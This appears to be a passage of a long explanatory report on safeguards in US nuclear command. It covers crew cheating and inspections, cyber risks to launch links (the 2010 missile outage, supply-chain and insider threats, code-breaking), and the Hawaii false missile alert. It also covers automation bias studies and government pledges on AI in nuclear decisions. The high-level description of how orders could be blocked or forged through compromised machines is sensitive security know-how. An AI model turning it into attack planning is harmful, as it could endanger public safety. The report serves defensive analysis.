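Many perfect scores should make an inspector suspicious. If all 200 officers in a wing were as good as the one in the earlier example, about 32 of them would get three perfect scores in a given month. If 150 did, the test might be too easy or officers might be sharing the answers. Crews also received practice tests, which could raise their scores without cheating. An unannounced test with new questions would help distinguish these explanations, and a simulator session would show whether officers could apply what they knew.

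A perfect inspection score isn't conclusive either. Malmstrom earned one in October 2013, during the period when officers were sharing answers. The inspectors may have correctly graded what they saw, but the unit had failed two months earlier and had prepared for their return.

Crews are most likely to take shortcuts when a rule is inconvenient, as in the blast door cases, which involved a meal and a repair visit. An inspector could compare visitors' entry times with officers' rest times. Cooks and repair teams would also know whether crews usually woke the second officer before opening the door.

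A unit that reports no small mistakes may be hiding them, especially if people lose duties or promotions for admitting them. Anonymous surveys can help uncover them. In the one after the Malmstrom scandal, many officers said they thought their leaders knew about the misconduct. Inspectors could run such surveys routinely, before a scandal gives people a reason to blame their commanders.

During a drill, one officer could deliberately break a rule in a harmless way to test whether the other objects or reports it. The more senior officer should break the rule, because the officer who lied about the blast door at Malmstrom said her commander had encouraged her to lie.

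## Cyber weaknesses in launch links and authentication

A launch crew can follow every rule and still do the wrong thing if someone has tampered with the computers or radio links that carry its orders. An intruder could also do harm in less dramatic ways than launching a missile, the scenario that public discussion tends to focus on. A safeguard against one kind of harm may be useless against another.

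### Four dangers

| Danger | Steps that people take | Codes and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| A crew accepts a false order | Two officers check the message; a second crew votes; a submarine confirms an unexpected order | Authentication and unlock codes |
| A genuine order doesn't get through | Another command post, crew or aircraft takes over | Several separate radio and cable links |
| Leaders believe a false warning | Duty officers assess the alarm and confer | Two kinds of sensor must agree |
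| Somebody corrupts a code or component before installation | Two-person handling, inspections, screening of staff | Sealed containers; regular code changes |

Blocking an order is easier than forging one, because a forger needs valid codes, while a blocker only has to break the links at the right moment. Backup links reduce the risk of blocking, but extra confirmation steps increase it, because each step depends on another message that an intruder could stop.

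Launch codes cannot stop a strike ordered because of a false warning. If the president believes the warning, the order is genuine and every code will match. Beyza Unal of Chatham House, a British research institute, told the New Statesman that her greatest worry was a leader making a faulty decision because of misinformation. She considered communications and command the most vulnerable parts of the nuclear weapons complex.

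Corruption before installation can lead to any of the other three dangers. It can also defeat backups, since two command posts that buy the same component from the same supplier may have the same hidden fault.

### Fifty missiles off the screen

Shortly before 2 a.m. on October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on Air Force records including phone transcripts, reports that an officer woke a colonel at 3:17 a.m. and began by saying that "nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead".

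The cause was a loose circuit card in a launch center's computer. A maintenance worker had installed it about ten hours earlier, and a gap of a sixteenth of an inch had opened at its connection. Launch centers take turns communicating with the missiles, and this one began transmitting in the wrong time slot. An Air Force spokesman said it "didn't wait to take its turn" (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*, contact returned after about 46 minutes, once crews had isolated the faulty center and shut it down. The Air Force found no sign of sabotage. Squadrons had lost contact in a similar way twice in 1998.

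A squadron's other launch centers can take over from one that goes silent, but they couldn't compensate for one that kept transmitting at the wrong times on a link they needed. Computer engineers call this a "babbling idiot" fault, which is an example of common-cause failure.

Accounts differ on how serious the outage was. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote that the crews could not have fired them on the president's orders or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them (*Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, New York Times, republished by Asharq Al-Awsat, 2017). Both accounts could be true, because officials said an airborne command post could have taken over from the crews. The public doesn't know how long that would have taken. According to the Federation of American Scientists'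 *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs*, the overall deterrent was unaffected because the country also had bombers and submarines.

The outage also weakened the safeguards against unauthorized launch. Crews can't object to another center's launch command if they can't monitor the missile. An unauthorized launch would still have required an unlock code from outside, so the Air Force had good reason to think such a launch was very unlikely, but it sent security teams to inspect all 50 sites, which took several hours.

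As accidents, such outages hardly affect readiness. Suppose that all three lasted 45 minutes, and that they were the only ones among nine squadrons in 12 years. The chance that a given squadron was out of contact at a random moment would then be

(3 × 0.75 hours) ÷ (9 × 12 × 8,766 hours) ≈ 1 in 420,000

A fault that looks harmless in an availability report could matter a great deal if an attacker could time it for a crisis.

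President Obama ordered an investigation into whether a hacker could get into the nuclear arsenal. The 88-page report, "Red Domino", has been secret since December 2011. Blair, citing officials involved, wrote that investigators found internet connections at the silos that could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, disabling the missiles for days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Blair and Morris may have disagreed about what counts as a serious flaw, but nobody can settle the question without the report. The weakness Blair described would have blocked genuine orders but could not, by itself, have launched a missile.

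### An order out of the blue

Blair also wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered a firewall weakness that could have let outsiders take control of a Navy radio transmitter in Maine, which sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. To guard against false orders, the Navy then required crews to verify any unexpected launch order through a second source before accepting it.

Controlling a transmitter would have let an intruder interrupt genuine orders, but it would not have supplied the codes needed to make a false order match the sealed authenticator on the submarine. The Navy still had reason to be alarmed. Until 1996 or 1997 its crews had everything they needed to launch, so no further code would have blocked a false order that passed the authentication check.

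The second-source rule mainly delays orders that come as a surprise. In a crisis, when a genuine order is most likely, the force would probably already be on higher alert, so the check would be less likely to delay the order. But a false order would also seem more believable in a crisis.

The evidence for this case is limited. Blair learned of it from interviews with military officials he didn't name. His 2018 statement that submarines would surface to confirm an unexpected order is consistent with this account, but it isn't independent evidence because it also comes from Blair.

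### "Protection through antiquity"

Air Force officers have argued that the Minuteman system is safe from hackers because it is old and isolated. Major Christopher Picinni, who managed launch codes, told Wiese that his colleagues called this "protection through antiquity", since most modern computers can't connect to the equipment. Another officer said the system was "off the grid" and that "Nobody could hack in", although he said it was self-contained only "in most situations".

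Isolation makes a remote attack much harder. Andrew Futter, a British scholar who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons, told VICE News that old systems aren't necessarily bad. People recognized computer errors in past false alarms, and he worried that staff might not understand newer systems well enough to do the same.

But isolation doesn't protect equipment from people whose work involves handling it. The faulty card in 2010 arrived through routine maintenance. In Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at a uranium plant whose computers had no internet connection, and experts think it got in on an infected USB stick. Minuteman launch centers have also used removable disks to load data and save crew logs, according to Nuclear Companion. *Nuclear Command and Control* warns designers to consider how an outsider might trick maintenance staff, who can do harm without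 intending to or having launch authority.

Attackers can also get around isolation through suppliers. Blair wrote that the United States lacked adequate control over the supply chain for nuclear components and used commercial hardware and software in critical networks. Old equipment may make this problem worse, because a buyer with few sources for a part can't be very selective about suppliers. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that one nuclear command system cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because obsolete parts were hard to find.

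The missiles also have to receive some signals from outside. A silo that can take a launch command from an aircraft needs a working radio receiver, so codes have to protect the receiver.

Old software is harder to attack only if few people know it. Britain installed a version of Windows XP on its missile submarines in 2008, and Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for it in 2014. The software was then outdated and familiar to hackers worldwide, although the submarines reportedly had special safeguards. Even obscure software offers less protection than it used to, because AI can help an attacker understand unfamiliar code. The attacker would still need a copy of the code and a way to reach the machine.

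### What auditors and outside experts found

The strongest public evidence of cyber weaknesses in American weapons in general comes from a 2018 GAO report. In a passage quoted in *Security Vulnerabilities in US Weapons Systems* (Schneier, 2018), GAO says that Pentagon testers took control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools and went largely undetected, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably only a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon hadn't tested every program or simulated every kind of threat.

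These tests covered weapons under development throughout the military, so they don't show that anyone could take over a Minuteman missile. They are more relevant to its replacement, which contractors are also building for the military in the same period.

In a February 2017 report on cyber deterrence, the Defense Science Board recommended a yearly assessment of how well the nuclear forces could withstand cyberattack and said that new nuclear systems should not be "networked by default". A few months earlier, the chair of an Air Force advisory board had predicted that future nuclear weapons systems would be "network-connected" and "cyber-enabled". James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told VICE News that nobody could fully protect networked devices and that he didn't see what advantage would justify the risk.

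Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, then the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, said he was "not concerned" about hacking, now or in the future, citing the talent at the national laboratories and in the Air Force. He may have had good classified evidence for this, but outsiders can't evaluate it.

Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, has warned about using the same new systems for nuclear and conventional operations. An enemy who broke into such a system to disrupt a conventional war might appear to be preparing a nuclear attack.

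### When the code is sound but the machine isn't

Better encryption, an obvious response to many of these findings, protects a message only between the machine that encodes it and the machine that checks it. An intruder who controls the machine that issues orders can attach a valid code to a false order, and one who controls the machine that checks them can make its screen show a false order as valid.

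Suppose that a forger has a 1 in a million chance of guessing an authentication code, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an intruder controls the issuing machine. The chance of a false order with a valid code is about

0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001

A much longer code might cut the chance of an attacker defeating it to 1 in a trillion. That would remove only about a thousandth of the total risk, leaving it at almost exactly 0.001. These numbers are invented, but a longer code adds little protection whenever the machine is much easier to compromise than the code.

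A second officer may not help if both officers read the same false display. They need evidence that the computer behind the display doesn't control. In a Minuteman launch center, a computer receives orders, sorts them and removes duplicates, but the officers authenticate an order by hand, using materials from a locked safe. This check should reveal any change the computer made to the order, provided the authentication code depends on the whole message.

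The hand check can't detect a false order if a compromised command center sends it with valid codes. Confirmation through a separate channel could detect it, as long as a different person sends the confirmation from a different machine. A second message from the same computer adds almost no assurance, even if it travels over another radio link.

Even when encryption confirms that a warning report came from a particular satellite station and wasn't altered on the way, the sensor may have been wrong or the software may have misinterpreted the signal. The United States therefore looks for confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

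### Code-breaking by AI and quantum computers

Advances in code-breaking affect some launch codes more than others. Quantum computers and AI cannot weaken one-time authentication codes, such as the straight-line code described earlier, because these codes are secure however powerful the forger's computer is.

Other parts of the system rely on difficult calculations for their security. A technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery shouldn't learn the code that unlocks every bomb. Designers therefore want a calculation that derives each weapon's code from a master code but is impractical to reverse. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that US systems do this with public-key cryptography, which lets someone know one key without learning its partner. The system therefore mixes codes that no computer can break with codes that a powerful enough computer might break.

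A large quantum computer could break the most widely used kinds of public-key cryptography, and longer keys would help little. The solution is to switch to methods based on other mathematical problems. Ciphers in which both sides share a secret key are less vulnerable. The best known quantum method for searching all the keys takes roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary search takes, so a 128-bit key would offer about as much protection as a 64-bit key does today. Doubling the key's length would restore the original protection.

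AI could help an attacker find mathematical flaws in a cipher or mistakes in the software that runs it. Nobody can calculate how soon that might happen, so designers should make ciphers replaceable. Defenders can also use AI to look for these flaws first.

A broken code matters more the longer it stays in use. An enemy who recorded an encrypted order and decrypted it ten years later might learn old war plans but couldn't use an expired code to launch anything. Keys built into hardware are a bigger concern, especially those used to verify that software updates are genuine, because they may stay in place for decades. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces among the risks of commercial innovation.

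### Sentinel's unfinished software

The United States is replacing its Minuteman missiles with Sentinel and building new silos, launch centers and communications systems. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the old infrastructure but found a lot of it too old or too expensive to upgrade. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the Air Force now plans 450 new silos and has begun another environmental review. More than 5,000 miles of fiber-optic cable will connect the new launch centers, which will be spread over 32,000 square miles in five states, according to Defense One (2026).

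The Sentinel ICBM's software is behind schedule. In February 2026 GAO reported that the Air Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, had not settled the software's design, how to measure its progress or a delivery schedule. Scanlon (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*, adds that the program will cost at least $141 billion. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures weren't ready.

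| Step | Timing given in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formal decision to proceed with development | By the end of 2026 (U.S. Air Force) |
| First test flight | 2027 (U.S. Air Force); March 2028 (GAO) |
| First missiles in service | Early 2030s (U.S. Air Force) |

The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* gives the dates for the decision and for entry into service. The missile is further along than the software. Stassis (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* that the program has assembled a complete inert missile upright.

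The delay may benefit security because designers can still change unfinished software. GAO also sees the current restructuring as a chance to improve the program's software tools and processes. But the delay may also create pressure to shorten testing. Public documents don't say how Sentinel will divide authentication between people and computers, or whether its designers have followed the Defense Science Board's advice on networking.

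The Air Force will have to keep Minuteman in service while it deploys Sentinel, so for some years it will need to protect two generations of equipment and train people to maintain both.

### The review Congress ordered

In a 2022 defense law, Congress required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons, their command system and the warning network. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the aim was to find better safeguards against unauthorized or mistaken use, including use caused by a false warning. The law cited new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The review was the first of its kind since the Kirkpatrick committee's in 1992.

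The review's findings are not public, and published accounts disagree about whether Congress has heard them. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, says that it ended shortly before President Trump took office in January 2025 and assumes from the new administration's silence that Congress had not yet been briefed. NTI helped persuade Congress to order the review and may have better information. A closed briefing, or one after Berghofer wrote, would explain the difference.

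At a 2024 meeting summarized in NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), British officials said that a specialist group inside the defense ministry reviews their nuclear system continuously and that the United States also reviews it every year. They opposed an American-style independent review, which they thought might be redundant. A continuous review can respond to a new cyber threat much sooner than one held every 30 years, but insiders may share assumptions that an outsider would question. Ministers couldn't tell even Parliament how the British reviews work.

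The American review may still lead to visible changes, as the 1992 report eventually did on submarines.

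## What happens when a confirmation step becomes software

Replacing a physical launch step with software can weaken it even if no intruder breaks into the system. A screen can request two approvals, run a countdown and show a red warning, yet protect less well than two keys on opposite sides of a room. A designer judging a replacement has to list what the physical step provided and check whether the software still provides it.

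### What a key turn supplies

After Rivet Save, launching a Minuteman missile required two officers at widely spaced switches, and either could refuse. It also required a code from outside and time for other crews to object. An officer was unlikely to turn a launch key absentmindedly, because few other tasks in the job involved a similar movement.

| What the physical step supplies | The protection survives if | The screen only displays it if |
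|---|---|---|
| Two people in two places | Each officer needs a personal token and a separate machine | One person can log in to both accounts |
| Two independent judgments | Neither officer sees the other's answer before giving one | Both officers approve the same recommendation |
| A secret kept elsewhere | The equipment can't work out the code before it arrives | The equipment already has the code and only checks for permission |
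| Delay | The crew can't alter the clock, and other people learn what is pending | The person making the request can skip the countdown |
| An act that feels grave | The last step still needs a dedicated switch | The last step is a click like any other |

Of the safeguards, a secret code best keeps its protective value when a confirmation step becomes software. If a missile needs a number that nobody in the launch center has, rewriting the center's software won't supply it. Software can even strengthen this protection by encrypting codes and changing them more often. But a program can also store the code itself and only check whether the user has permission to use it. The crew would see no difference, but anyone able to alter the program could remove the check.

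Two approvals are easier to lose. An officer has to be in the room to turn a key, whereas anyone with the officer's password can approve from the officer's account. Suppose each of two officers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to launch without orders. The chance that both are willing is 1 in a million. Now suppose five administrators can each reset both passwords, and each is as likely to be disloyal as an officer. The chance that at least one is disloyal is

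1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or 1 in 200. If every reset takes two administrators, the chance drops to about 1 in 100,000, because there are ten possible pairs. The numbers are invented, but they show why the two-person rule has to cover the people who manage the accounts.

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) raise a similar concern about companies that supply AI models to armed forces. A supplier can update a model, change what it refuses to do or withdraw it, and so shape a decision without any formal authority over it. Having a person somewhere in the chain doesn't solve this. Wei and Shu propose keeping approval and record-keeping in state-owned systems and preventing a model's output from triggering an action by itself. Their paper is an argument about design and reports no experiment.

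### Hawaii, January 13, 2018

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The last safeguard before the alert went out was a confirmation box on a screen. The system could only warn the public, not launch weapons, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, investigated the failure and published far more detail than governments release about nuclear command.

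*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation to the commission, describes a drill that went wrong around the 8 a.m. shift change. The night supervisor wanted to test the incoming officers without notice. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift and wasn't there to oversee it. At 8:05 the night supervisor called the watch center, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used wording meant for a real alert, including "this is not a drill".

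Three officers heard the call over a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 the officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes.

The confirmation box asked the same question for tests and real messages, and it didn't display the text of the message again. Officers used the same login for both. According to infonews.ca, the agency had run six missile drills in the previous eight days, so its staff had plenty of practice going through these steps when nothing was at stake.

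If the officer believed that a missile was coming, "yes" was the honest answer, and a clearer menu and confirmation box would probably not have changed it. The FCC's staff couldn't fully judge this account because the officer refused to speak to them. A confirmation box can catch an accidental click, but it is little use against a mistaken belief, because the person who holds the belief is also the one confirming the action.

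The other officers had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill, but no rule required anyone to ask them. They learned that a real alert had gone out when their colleague's phone sounded at 8:08. McGinnis, an FCC official, concluded in testimony to a Senate committee (*Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2018) that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one employee believed the threat was real. This is probably right, but an officer who has just heard a colleague announce a missile may judge less independently than one who has to answer first.

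Calling Pacific Command back would have provided better evidence than a colleague's opinion, because the command already knew there was no missile. In a real attack, however, each minute spent checking would leave people less time to find shelter. Senator Brian Schatz wanted to remove the relay, arguing in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), that the federal government would know about a missile first and should therefore warn the public itself.

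### Thirty-eight minutes

At 8:12 the agency cancelled further transmission of the alert, but this didn't remove it from phones or tell anyone that it was false. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor, who didn't know his Twitter password, shared it at 8:24. At 8:27 staff met to discuss sending a correction through the alert system. They called the Federal Emergency Management Agency at 8:30, and after 45 seconds everyone on the call agreed on the type of message. That correction went out at 8:45.

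A template made the false alert quick to send, but nobody had prepared one for retracting it. Calls from the public also swamped the agency's phone lines. Its staff had access to a priority calling service, but none reported using it, according to *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a summary by NPSTC, a public safety communications group.

Afterward the agency wrote a correction template, suspended missile drills and asked its software vendor to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. It also began requiring two officers to log in and validate every alert and test. The FCC's final report recommended that confirmation boxes use specific language and that agencies limit who can change a drill message.

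The second login fixes the most serious gap, but because the rule also covers tests, the second officer will nearly always be approving something harmless. The agency would also need to make sure that no single administrator could use both accounts.

In June 2026 the FCC proposed letting participants in the national Emergency Alert System run its functions in software instead of on dedicated hardware.

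### Warnings that people stop reading

People learn to click through a confirmation box that appears every time. If a watch center sends three tests a week and makes one serious mistake in ten years, its staff will correctly answer "yes" about 1,500 times for the one time they should answer "no".

Psychologists call this loss of response "habituation." *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings as they were repeated and became less likely to obey them. It recommends cutting redundant interruptions and saving the rest for serious concerns. The study is weak evidence about trained staff in a watch center, because its participants were paid American chatbot users and the test was too short to show whether they would keep heeding the warnings after the novelty wore off.

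Interruptions can still be useful. In *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people using AI assistants, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) concluded that warnings should interrupt the task and make checking easy. In Hawaii, a warning box that appeared only for live alerts and told the officer how to reach Pacific Command would have met both conditions. It might have helped even an officer who believed the threat was real, because it would have offered a way to get new evidence instead of asking whether the officer was sure.

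### Deferring to a machine's advice

Launch software could also advise officers, for example by comparing an order with the stored codes and displaying "valid". The danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. People may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it.

Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was a simulation, and its error rate was higher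 than anyone would knowingly accept in a launch aid, but the result shows that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

Training people about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, compared doctors who received error-free advice with doctors who received some wrong advice. The first group scored 84.9%, and the second scored about 14 percentage points lower. Some of that gap may come from receiving less correct advice rather than from trusting wrong advice.

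The closest military evidence is more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

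In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way.

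The cadets' military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it, because the public survey took place in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, when people had more experience with AI. The cadets were students doing a short exercise, and the study didn't test whether they would miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials. They may have distrusted the AI or just been confident in their first answer.

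In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a key threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers but replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones, which is about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small for firm statistical tests.

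*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers with little reason to check the advice carefully. The survey suggests that lack of incentive explains much of the effect, but it can't explain all of it, since the radiologists were experts reading mammograms.

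The timing of the advice may matter too. The cadets and the tumor experts committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas the radiologists apparently had the suggestion in front of them as they read. The difficulty of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI.

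Comparing a code with a card is quick and has a definite answer, so officers might defer to a machine less on that task than radiologists do. Officers might defer more to a machine's assessment of an ambiguous warning, because they could hardly check it themselves.

### One aid, two officers

Suppose an aid is wrong 1 time in 100, and each of two officers independently accepts a wrong recommendation 70% of the time. Both accept a wrong recommendation in

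0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0049

or 0.49% of cases. For the two independent officers in the earlier example, who each err 1 time in 100, the figure is 0.01%. The pair with the aid is 49 times as likely to go wrong together, although the aid is exactly as accurate as either officer alone. The aid's mistake is a common cause of failure, because it reaches both officers at once.

The 70% is an assumption, and the experiments suggest a wide range of possible values.

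| Rate at which each officer goes wrong when the aid is wrong | Both go wrong | Compared with two separate judges |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3%, like the cadets | 0.007% | 0.7 times |
| 18.2%, like the young public | 0.033% | 3.3 times |
| 54.5%, like very experienced radiologists | 0.30% | 30 times |
| 70%, as assumed above | 0.49% | 49 times |
| 80.2%, like inexperienced radiologists | 0.64% | 64 times |

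The two arrangements are equally safe when each officer accepts 10% of wrong recommendations. If officers are as skeptical as the cadets, the aid helps slightly. The radiologists' rates overstate deference somewhat, because the radiologists would have misread some mammograms without any advice. None of the figures for the aid include mistakes officers make when the aid is right.

Adding people is an inefficient fix. At 70% acceptance, the procedure would have to require agreement from 13 officers to bring the rate back below 0.01% (0.7¹³ ≈ 0.0097). If the second officer always followed the first, the rate would be 0.7%, the same as with one officer.

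### Remedies and their evidence

The most effective remedy in this example is to keep the aid away from one officer, who judges the order from a source outside the aid's computer, such as a sealed card. Both then go wrong on a mistaken recommendation in

0.01 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.00007

or 0.007% of cases, one-seventieth of the rate when both see the aid. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the paired nurses in the earlier trial fell well short of full independence.

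Another option is to make officers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which this reduced overreliance. Officers could still change their answers afterward, but the record would show how often they did and whether the changes were improvements.

An aid that explains itself isn't necessarily safer, though designers often assume it is. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently help and can occasionally make people trust wrong advice more. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged the work of an AI that was usually right, and it was hard to give them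 useful help once they could see the AI's answer.

Requiring officers to give their own reasons has less direct support, and a typed reason can become a stock phrase. A prompt is more useful if the officer can answer it only by looking at the evidence, for example by copying the time of the order from a separate message. The system should then compare the answer with the correct one.

A timed delay would probably have worked in Hawaii. The other officers knew the call was a drill, so a one-minute hold with a loud alarm would have given them a chance to intervene. If everyone in the room had believed the same false message, the delay would have helped only if someone used it to call Pacific Command. The tumor study gives only limited support for longer deliberation, because time pressure affected the size of the errors but not how often experts gave up a right answer.

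Drills with planted errors let people experience a wrong recommendation before one matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore stop checking an aid that is right 99 times in 100. An officer who handles eight of its recommendations a month would receive a wrong one about once a year. Planting an error in one of every ten would give the officer about ten a year.

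These drills can also measure whether an aid is safe to use. In the example above, each officer had to accept fewer than 10% of wrong recommendations for the pair to do better with the aid than without it. Someone who accepted exactly 10% would catch 29 planted errors in a row only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). An officer therefore has to catch at least 29 in a row before an inspector can be reasonably confident that the officer's true acceptance rate is below 10%.

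Planted errors can also make officers so suspicious that they reject correct advice and delay a genuine order. Drills should include many correct recommendations and score officers both on accepting wrong advice and on rejecting correct advice. They also need three safeguards that Hawaii's drill lacked: a separate login, a supervisor who knows what is happening, and isolation from the live system.

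## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

No government has announced that it lets artificial intelligence decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and several have promised to leave that decision to people. They have said much less about using AI in the work that leads up to that decision. A launch officer can check a code against a card without a computer, but a president facing a missile warning can't inspect the satellite data and has to trust the people or software that interpreted it.

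### What AI does and what people still do

Governments don't publish a list of the AI in their nuclear command systems. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the current uses of AI across the nuclear enterprise.

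AI could sort sensor signals and estimate whether they indicate an attack. It could also update targets, draft strike options, detect intrusions into communications systems and route messages around damaged links. According to published accounts of American procedure, people still assess the warning, choose the plan, authenticate the order and turn the keys.

A routing program without access to the codes can only delay or block a launch order, whereas a faulty warning program could lead a president to give a genuine launch order for a bad reason. A cautious designer would therefore automate communications well before automating warning systems.

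Nuclear command also depends on intelligence from the rest of the military, which is adopting AI quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" force that uses AI to help at every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

### What governments have promised

Most official promises use some version of the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person makes or approves a decision before a machine carries it out, though the details vary.

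| Date | Source | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British defence AI policy | "Human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times |
| July 2022 | Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
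| November 2024 | President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US defense law for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the need for human action to carry them out |
| November 2026 | President Trump and Xi, as described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI; no autonomous "major military actions" |

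The joint paper and the American review go furthest because they cover the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself. Read strictly, they would require a person at every important step of warning and intelligence. But they apply only to "critical" actions, and they don't define which actions are critical or what the person must be able to do. In February 2023 the United States put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI, but the version that other governments endorsed that November omitted it.

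The Biden and Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response without violating the statement, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

The 2024 law is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on autonomous nuclear launch, but it didn't pass. Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 defense bill in October 2026, when the Center for American Progress urged it to include limits on military AI in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A Senate panel had already approved some rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

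The newest promise covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement but requires less human control. Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Bessent was summarizing the agreement in a television interview and didn't mention nuclear weapons. A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

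### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. CNN reported the incident on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four unnamed sources.

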